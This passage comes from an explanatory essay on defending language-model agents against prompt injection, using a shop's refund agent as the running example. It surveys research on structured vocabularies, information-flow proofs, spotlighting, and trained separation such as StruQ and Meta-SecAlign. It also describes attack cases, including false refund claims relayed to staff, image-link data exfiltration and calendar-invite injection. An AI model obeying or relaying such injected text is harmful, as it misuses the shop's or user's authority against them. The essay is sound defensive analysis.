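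The shop should therefore design the acting side as if the attacker chose every value in the handoff. The earlier checks on who may set an argument still apply to every field, whatever its type. The amount should come from the shop's records, not the handoff. The shop also has to write the enum values itself, or they could carry the customer's words to the privileged model.

### A vocabulary learned from ordinary conversations

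Agents that negotiate with one another need to exchange more than a handful of fields. *Firewalls to Secure Dynamic LLM Agentic Networks* (Abdelnabi, Gomaa and colleagues, 2025) studies a personal assistant that plans a trip, looks for a home or buys insurance by talking to another company's agent. That agent may try to push an expensive option or extract private information through messages that look like normal business.

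Their language converter translates each incoming message into a fixed vocabulary before the assistant reads it. A language model first rewrites the message as JSON fields, such as a star rating or a price per night. Ordinary software then removes any field that isn't in the vocabulary and any value of the wrong type. It also replaces names with identifiers, so a hotel whose name contains an instruction reaches the assistant as `hotel_3`. The software restores the real name in the assistant's outgoing messages.

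An attacker may be able to manipulate the rewriting model, but its output still has to pass the software check. The guarantee comes from that check on the finished text, so the model doesn't need a decoding mask. Abdelnabi and colleagues use a model for this first step because a conventional parser would have to anticipate every way of writing a date or a price.

They also have a model write the vocabulary from conversations without attacks. Conversations with attacks might have led the model to add fields that no legitimate task needs, such as a full medical history. The resulting vocabularies have between 112 and 217 fields.

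The test used ConVerse, a benchmark with 864 attacks. The table gives the results for GPT-5 on travel planning. Security attacks are attempts to change what the assistant does, while privacy attacks are attempts to extract information. The second firewall makes the user's data less specific before the assistant sees it, for example by replacing an exact age with "adult".

| Protection | Security attacks that succeeded | Privacy attacks that succeeded |
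|---|---|---|
| None | 55.32% | 88.51% |
| Language converter | 1.09% | 20.67% |
| Second firewall | 30.77% | 29.33% |
| Both | 3.26% | 7.77% |

The difference between 1.09% and 3.26% is within the margin of error. During the security attacks, the assistant covered 94.49% of the task's required parts with the converter alone and 95.44% without protection. The judge, also GPT-5, rated the plans made with the converter higher.

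This vocabulary is much less narrow than a Boolean. Even if each field had only two possible values, 112 fields would carry 112 bits per message, and a negotiation has many messages. Its protection depends mainly on what the fields mean. It has a field for the price of a room but none for urgency, flattery or requests to ignore the budget. The company's agent can still give a false price or use legitimate fields to ask for personal data. Abdelnabi and colleagues note that assistants tend to share too much even when they read only clean, structured input, which helps to explain why a fifth of the privacy attacks succeeded with the converter alone.

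### What the LLMbda calculus proves

All these designs depend on untrusted text affecting only what the developer expects. In *AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow*, Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) prove a version of this property for the LLMbda calculus, a small programming language for agents. Every value has a label, and so does the conversation with the model. A program can copy a conversation, clear the copy and let the model read untrusted text there, so developers can implement a quarantined model in a few lines of code.

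The main theorem is about noninterference, which means that values an observer may not see have no effect on what the observer does see. Take two runs of the same program whose inputs differ only in untrusted values, and let μ and ν be the probabilities of their possible trusted results. The theorem deals in probabilities because a model may answer the same prompt differently each time. If both runs always finish, μ and ν are identical. Otherwise the theorem limits the distance between them:

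Δ(μ, ν) ≤ (div(μ) + div(ν)) / 2,

where Δ is half the sum of the differences in probability, and div is the chance that a run doesn't finish, for instance because a policy check stopped it. An attacker's text may therefore influence whether the agent finishes, but has no other effect on results labelled trusted. The same holds for secrets and public results.

The theorem covers every program in the language, including agents that write and run their own code, and Garby and colleagues checked the proof with Lean. The guarantee for FIDES is narrower because it covers secret data that the agent passes on directly, but not what an observer could infer from the agent's choice of tools.

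Garby and colleagues describe two leaks in CaMeL. CaMeL updates a variable's label only when the program changes that variable, so a program can reveal a secret by leaving a variable unchanged, with its public label intact. CaMeL also retries failed plans in a loop that it doesn't track. Each failure can reveal one bit, and enough retries can reveal the whole secret.

The proof assumes that the developer labels the sources correctly and puts checks on every tool that could do harm. The language also treats all tools and data sources as part of the program, which Garby and colleagues list as a limitation because real agents use outside services.

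The most important condition for narrow types is that the guarantee about trusted results holds only for programs that never *endorse* an untrusted value, which means relabelling it as trusted. Accepting a category or a yes-or-no answer from the quarantined model is an endorsement. For programs that endorse values, Garby and colleagues prove that endorsement can't leak secrets, but they prove nothing about what the attacker can do with the endorsed value.

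They sketch a safer version that endorses a value only if it is on a fixed list. A list of *n* values should let through at most log₂ *n* bits each time, the same measure that FIDES uses to order its types, but they leave the formal proof of this limit to future work. The order of the steps matters because, if the program checks an untrusted value against the list before endorsing it, the check is a decision based on untrusted data, and everything that follows from it stays untrusted. Their version therefore endorses a copy first and releases it only if it is on the list.

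Garby and colleagues also built an agent in the language and ran it on AgentDojo's banking tasks with three models. Two of 1,296 attacks succeeded, both against GPT-5.2 on the same task. In that task, the user asks the agent to pay a bill described in a file, and the attacker has replaced the file's contents. For 97 of the 144 task-attack pairs, the attacker needed a tool call that the agent's plan would never contain, so planning before reading any untrusted text was enough to stop these attacks.

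Without endorsement, the agent blocked the attack on the bill but completed fewer ordinary tasks. With Qwen3.7-plus, for example, it completed 62.5% of them instead of 75%. A fixed list wouldn't have helped, because the developer couldn't have known the account number on a new bill in advance. Garby and colleagues justify the endorsement by the user's request, since somebody who asks an agent to pay the bill in a file has chosen to trust the file. The shop's customers have no authority to make that choice for the shop.

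## Actions whose content is ordinary language

A few numbers and categories may be enough for the shop's agent to decide on a refund. But the agent also replies to complaints, leaves notes for staff and writes to the supplier's agent, and all of these actions require sentences. The shop can bar strings from passing between two of its own models, but it can't bar them from these actions.

Suppose the agent has a tool for writing to colleagues, with three fields:

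```json
"to":      { "enum": ["returns team", "warehouse"] },
"subject": { "enum": ["damaged item", "missing item", "other"] },
"body":    { "type": "string", "maxLength": 600 }
```

A decoder that enforced this whole schema would guarantee an approved recipient, a standard subject and a short message. The body could still read: "The manager has approved a refund of 500 for order A-20471. Please pay it today." A dishonest customer made this claim in a complaint, and the agent passed it on as fact. Every parser handles the message correctly, and escaping it for a web page only ensures that staff see it as written. The attack works even if the agent has no refund tool, because somebody on the returns team can pay the refund.

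In an account of its own defences, Microsoft (2025) gives a similar example in which an attacker gets an assistant to email phishing links to the user's colleagues. The messages pass the usual checks for forged senders because they come from the user's account.

A grammar for the message body can remove some dangers. For example, an attacker may get a model to write a message with an image whose web address contains private data. When the reader's browser fetches the image, it sends that data to the attacker's server, even if the reader clicks nothing. Microsoft uses fixed rules to block this route and certain untrusted links. A grammar without image tags or links would do much the same, because the harm comes from software that interprets the message. But a grammar cannot ensure that the message's claims are true, such as a claim that the manager approved the refund.

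### Why escaping needs a grammar

The argument that escaping has no counterpart for ordinary language has three premises:

1. Escaping needs a reader with a fixed grammar, which determines what counts as an instruction.
2. It needs a form of the text that this reader treats as inert, but from which the reader can still recover the content.
3. People and language models have no such grammar, and they may understand a text even through an encoding.

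If all three are true, no function can rewrite a message so that its reader is certain to treat it only as data.

Escaping needs a fixed grammar, because whoever writes the escaping function has to predict what the parser will do. But escaping isn't the only way to separate instructions from data. Early telephone networks sent control signals down the same line as the callers' voices, so people could make free calls by playing the right tones into the phone. Engineers solved this by moving the signals to a separate channel, where no sound on the line could imitate them. A parameterised query protects a database in a similar way. So a reader that escaping can't protect might still be safe if it had two separate inputs and took instructions from only one.

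An inert form of a sentence is harder to imagine than an inert form of code. A browser can display a script tag without running it, because displaying and running are separate operations. But a reader has to understand a sentence to use it, and understanding a false claim may be enough to make the reader act on it. Encoding the sentence doesn't solve this, because sufficiently capable models can read common encodings directly, as Hines, Lopez and colleagues (2024) note in *Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting*. An encoding that the model couldn't read would also hide the text it needs.

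Models can, however, learn to handle a command without obeying it. *Meta-SecAlign* (Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models could rewrite sentences that were phrased as commands. An ordinary Llama model with 70 billion parameters paraphrased 19.8% of them correctly, compared with 78.9% after training against prompt injection. This is some evidence against a strict reading of the premise about inert forms, though 78.9% is far from a guarantee. The result also doesn't help with the claim about the manager, which contains no command to the model.

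The premise about people and models is well supported for models. Models receive labels that separate the user's text from other text, such as a tool's output, but Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) found in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* that models judge who is speaking by how the text sounds. Inside the model, text that imitates a trusted speaker is represented much like text from that speaker. The degree of this confusion, measured before the model had written any output, predicted whether an attack would succeed.

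People can use quotation marks or attribution to show whose words they are repeating. A clerk who reads "the customer says that the manager has approved this refund" knows that the claim is the customer's and may check it. But this depends on the clerk's judgement, and a busy clerk may pay the refund without checking.

### The confused deputy

In security, a deputy is a program that acts for others with powers they don't have. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) tells a nearly true story about such a program at Tymshare, a company that sold time on its computers.

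The deputy was a compiler, a program that translates source code into a form the computer can run. Tymshare wanted it to record statistics about its use, so the operating system allowed it to write files in the compiler's directory. The company's billing file was in the same directory. Users could name a file to receive debugging output, and one user named the billing file. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission, and the debugging output overwrote the billing information.

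Hardy argues that the code for writing the debugging output was correct. But the compiler had authority from two sources, the company and the user, and no way to specify which one to use. Checking for the billing file's name wouldn't have been enough, because the directory contained other sensitive files and might later contain more.

His solution is a capability, which both identifies a file and gives permission to write to it. The company gives the compiler a capability for the statistics file, and the user supplies one for the debugging output. A user without access to the billing file can't supply a capability for it, so the compiler can't mistakenly use the company's authority on the user's behalf.

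The shop's agent also acts on a customer's words with the shop's authority. David C, of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, recommends thinking of prompt injection as an attack on a deputy of this kind, instead of as code injection. He reasons that a database engine handles instructions and data differently, so a defence can enforce the difference, whereas a language model only predicts the next token. Detecting attacks, marking data and training models to prefer genuine instructions are all attempts to add a distinction that the technology doesn't have.

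He calls a language model an "inherently confusable deputy" because he thinks the classic problem can be solved but this one can't. The capability solution works for the compiler because a programmer knows whose authority should apply at each line that writes a file. A model has no separate lines of code for the shop's business and the customer's. The program around it can still attach authority to each action, as `check_refund` does with the shop's records, but not to each sentence of an email.

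His post is more cautious than that phrase may suggest. It says there is a "good chance" that prompt injection will never have a full remedy like the one for SQL injection, and it argues this from how models work but doesn't prove it. It advises reducing the likelihood and impact of attacks. A system that can't tolerate the remaining risk may be a poor use for a language model.

Under a rule from an online discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista, a model that processes text from somebody should have its privileges drop to that person's. David C finds the rule attractively simple. According to The Record's *UK intelligence warns AI 'prompt injection' attacks might never go away*, its author acknowledged that it would "massively limit the capabilities of AI agents". The shop's agent could still write to the returns team, as customers can, but the team would have to give the message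 no more weight than a customer's own email. Otherwise the staff become the confused deputies, using the shop's authority to do what a customer wants.

### An attempted proof

Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, try to turn this kind of argument into mathematics. A model converts each token into a list of numbers called an embedding, and uses the same conversion for trusted and untrusted text. Suppose someone sees only one of the model's internal representations and has to guess which kind of text it came from. If both kinds are equally common, the lowest possible error rate is

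P = ½ (1 − TV),

where TV, the total variation distance, measures how little the two sets of representations overlap. It is 1 if they don't overlap at all, and 0 if they are identical. With a TV of 0.98, even the best method would be wrong 1% of the time.

The overlap is obvious for single tokens, because "please" has the same embedding whoever wrote it. But Pant and colleagues assume that some overlap remains after the model combines each token with its context.

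The proof's security property requires the model's decisions about tools and permissions to stay the same when an attacker rewords or encodes a text without changing its meaning. This also differs from resistance to prompt injection, because a model that obeyed every injected command, however worded, would satisfy the property. So the proof gives a reason to doubt guarantees that rely on the model alone, but it doesn't establish that David C is right.

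The theorem also doesn't apply to systems that process trusted and untrusted text separately, or to systems in which an outside program authorises actions, so it doesn't rule out most of the tool-call defences described earlier. However, an outside program's approval to send an email doesn't make the email's contents true.

### Marking untrusted text

Spotlighting is meant to help the model distinguish untrusted text from the developer's instructions. The program changes the untrusted text in one of three ways, and the developer instructs the model not to obey anything in the changed text.

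- **Delimiting** puts special symbols before and after the text.
- **Datamarking** puts a symbol throughout the text, as in `The^lid^arrived^cracked`.
- **Encoding** rewrites the whole text in a standard code such as base64.

Hines and colleagues tested delimiters, datamarking and encoding on GPT models from 2023, using 1,000 documents that each told the model to reply with a single keyword. When GPT-3.5 Turbo summarised the documents without a defence, between 50% and 60% of the attacks succeeded. Delimiters roughly halved the rate, datamarking reduced it to 3.1%, and encoding reduced it to zero. On a question-answering task, 8.0% of attacks succeeded against datamarking and 1.8% against encoding.

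Datamarking did not lower GPT-3.5 Turbo's scores on four standard language tests. Encoding did, because the model made mistakes when decoding the text, though GPT-4 mostly handled encoded text well. "Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting" recommends encoding only for the most capable models, and advises against delimiters because an attacker who learns them can imitate them.

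A program that uses datamarking can choose a new random marker for each request. If it picks *k* characters from a set of *N*, an attacker has a 1 in *Nᵏ* chance of guessing the marker. An attacker could also guess the marks that SQLCheck put around user input, but SQLCheck's parser enforced them. Spotlighting only instructs the model to respect the marks.

Google's *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) describes a version of spotlighting that inserts a marker every eight characters. The paper reports that this worked mainly by breaking up the tokens in the attacker's key phrases, which made the model less likely to react to them. It therefore isn't clear that spotlighting works by showing the model a boundary. The same defence would probably work less well against attacks in some other languages.

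Microsoft classes spotlighting as a probabilistic defence, meaning that it makes attacks less likely to succeed but can't rule them out. Microsoft now offers it to customers alongside Prompt Shields, its attack detector. Spotlighting adds little overhead and doesn't need access to the model's weights, so the shop may as well use it for incoming complaints. But it stopped only a minority of the parameter-poisoning attacks described earlier.

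### Training models on separate channels

*StruQ* (Chen, Piet and colleagues, 2024) proposes an equivalent of the parameterised query for language models. The developer sends the instructions and the data separately. A front end removes anything in the data that could imitate a reserved separator, then uses those separators to join the two parts. The model learns from examples in which the data contains extra instructions and the right response ignores them.

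The front end can guarantee which channel a piece of text arrives in, because the reserved separators have a fixed form. The model's response to the text in each channel depends on its training. On Llama and Mistral models, StruQ reduced the success rate of every attack written by hand to below 2%, with little or no loss of usefulness. But Chen and colleagues describe it as "not yet fully secure".

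A model that learns a boundary, instead of having one enforced, can learn the wrong one. This happened with SecAlign, a later method from some of the same researchers. Its training examples always put the injected instruction at the end of the data, so the model learned to ignore whatever instruction came last. In many agent tasks, that was the user's own request. Meta-SecAlign corrected this by varying the position of the injected instruction, and also used the model's own earlier responses as training examples. The table shows results for Llama 3.3 70B on AgentDojo, with a fixed set of attacks.

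| Model | Tasks completed, no attack | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 59.8% | 14.7% |
| SecAlign | 6.2% | 0% |
| Meta-SecAlign | 84.5% | 1.9% |

The rise in completed tasks occurred only with this Llama model, which had often failed to make tool calls or had repeated them. On the other models tested, Meta-SecAlign reduced task completion by about two percentage points or less.

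Adaptive attackers, who revise their text after each failure, have defeated earlier defences most of the time and the newest ones far less often. In *SecOPD*, adaptive attacks on Qwen3.6-27B succeeded 94.0% of the time against Meta-SecAlign and 9.0% of the time against the new defence. In *SecPO*, Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026) ran a different test that allowed 800 attempts at each AgentDojo task. Their defence reduced the attack success rate from 78.8% to 8.8%, with no noticeable loss on nine benchmarks of ordinary performance.

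This is rapid progress, and it weakens any claim that training can't help. Still, an attacker with enough attempts could succeed on about one task in eleven. No number of attempts can turn the value in a correct parameterised query into SQL. *Prompt Control-Flow Integrity* (2026) points out that StruQ needs a changed interface and a retrained model, which may be difficult for developers who rent a closed model. The shop would have to depend on its provider to make these changes.

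These defences are also designed for cases where the user is honest and the program can identify which text to distrust. An attack counts as successful when the model carries out an injected instruction. This approach suits a customer's email poorly, because the email may contain requests that the shop wants to fulfil, such as sending the replacement to a new address. It may also contain false claims, which a model can repeat without following any injected instruction.

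### A fixed plan with a free message

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues give an example that separates the choice of an action from its content. A user asks an assistant to send today's schedule to the user's boss, John Doe. Before it reads the calendar, the assistant writes a plan like this:

```python
events = calendar.read(today)
message = model("format this data", events)
email.write(message, "john.doe@company.com")
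```

Anyone who can send the user a calendar invitation can put text in the calendar. By the time a model reads this text, the plan is fixed, so the text can't add another tool call or change the recipient, but it can change the message in any way the attacker likes. The boss might receive a false schedule, or a request that seems to come from the user.

Like the value in a parameterised query, the message can't alter the structure around it. But a database only stores or compares the value, while the boss reads the message and may follow any instructions in it.

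A quarantined model wouldn't help, because the boss would still read what it wrote. In a 2025 post about the paper by Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, Willison argues that once a model has read potentially malicious text, developers should treat everything it writes as under the attacker's control.

A fixed plan is still worth having because it limits the attacker to changing the wording of an email that the user had already decided to send. For an email and calendar assistant, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues think it very unlikely that untrusted data should ever determine which actions to take or in what order, so fixing the plan removes little useful flexibility.

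### Approved recipients and fixed wording

A list of approved recipients can stop the agent from sending private data to a stranger, but it also blocks legitimate messages to new contacts. It gives less protection against messages that try to persuade an approved recipient to do something harmful. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn against treating emails within an organisation as safe, because an attacker may want a colleague to approve a sensitive action or ignore an alert.

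When the shop replies to a complaint, the approved recipient may be the attacker. The list of approved recipients then only stops the agent from emailing other people, so the shop also has to keep other customers' data out of anything the agent reads while writing the reply. Even a reply without private data can do harm, since a customer might get the agent to insult the company and then publish a screenshot.

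Fixed templates give much stronger protection. The agent chooses one of the shop's messages, and the program fills the gaps from its records:

```text
We have refunded {amount} for order {order_id}.
The money should reach your card within five days.
```

Having the agent choose a message written by the developer and fill in its gaps restores the separation between the developer's words and the values, which escaping depends on. The agent can still choose the wrong message, but it can't add a promise the developer didn't write. A gap that accepts any string would weaken this protection, because a customer could register a sentence as their name. Escaping would make the sentence harmless to the browser, but the recipient could still read it.

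An agent limited to templates cannot give an answer that nobody planned for. A customer who asks whether the cracked lid is safe to use until the new one arrives may get a paragraph about delivery times. The shop would have to send such questions to staff, who would then do work the agent was meant to save them.

A compromise is to let a model write freely but keep the customer's message out of its input. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe a customer who tries to talk a car dealer's chatbot into a large discount. The system turns the request into a database query, then removes the customer's words before a model writes the answer from the results. The customer can influence which results come back but can't dictate the wording of the reply. The reply may sound impersonal, since the model that writes it has no access to how the customer phrased the request.

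### What staff see before they act

For messages to people, the closest thing to escaping is to show where the words came from. The shop's staff page could display the order record's figure for the amount paid, the customer's complaint in quotation marks, and the agent's summary under a separate heading. The claim about the manager would then appear as something the customer wrote.

This works best when the program copies text without changes. When the agent summarises a complaint, a single sentence mixes its own judgement with the customer's influence. Under Willison's rule, the whole summary should carry a warning, but staff will probably stop reading a warning that appears on every summary. The shop could leave out the summary for large refunds, but it would lose some of the time the agent saves.

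Labels are even less reliable when a model reads them. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) describes delimiters and role labels as useful, but concludes that they "do not create a hard security boundary".

A person can also approve each message before it goes out. In Outlook, Microsoft's assistant can draft an email, but the user has to approve and send it. Microsoft considers this kind of confirmation potentially very effective, though less convenient.

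Beurer-Kellner and colleagues are more guarded about human review. Reviewing a draft is fairly easy on a desktop computer but much harder through a voice assistant, and even a careful reviewer can miss data hidden in invisible characters. A grammar that excludes such characters would solve the second problem, so constrained decoding can make human review more reliable.

The reviewer also needs facts to check the text against. A user can compare a drafted schedule with the calendar, and a clerk can look up what a customer paid, but neither can check a sentence about a phone call that nobody recorded.

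### Restricted languages between agents

When both sides are programs, they can agree to avoid ordinary language. In CBCL, O'Connor gives agents eight basic kinds of message, such as telling, asking and replying. Agents can add vocabulary for their own field by defining a dialect. The shop and its supplier might use one for returns, and could then report a cracked lid in either of these ways:

```lisp
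(tell @supplier "The lid was cracked on arrival.")

(lang returns
  (report-damage "A-20417" :part "lid"))
```

The `report-damage` message has a fixed structure that ordinary software can act on. The dialect defines it as a template, which the receiving program expands into one of the basic messages.

In CBCL, agents can send each other new dialects while running, so a malicious agent might try to send a dangerous one. CBCL accepts a dialect only if it passes three checks. The dialect's definitions can't refer to themselves, directly or through one another; the dialect must stay within set limits on size, depth and time; and it can't redefine the eight basic messages. O'Connor proved in Lean that the language stays unambiguous however many accepted dialects an agent adds. Parsing and checking a simple message takes less than 400 nanoseconds, which is fast enough for practical use.

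The restrictions exclude some useful checks. A dialect can't add up the items on an invoice or require that a reply refer to an earlier message. Developers have to write those checks in their own programs.

CBCL's parser always keeps a dialect's definitions separate from a message's content, and O'Connor argues that this addresses the parser-level weakness behind prompt injection. But the `tell` message above contains an ordinary English sentence, and a language model that reads it could still follow an instruction inside it. To avoid this, the supplier could accept only dialect messages with narrow types, or make sure that no model reads the strings. The agents could then discuss only what their dialects cover.

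CBCL provides, in O'Connor's words, "syntactic safety but not semantic agreement". A dialect can include examples of how its messages should expand, and the receiving agent can test whether it gets the same results. This catches mistakes in the templates, but the shop's agent can still send a well-formed `report-damage` message about a lid that was never cracked.
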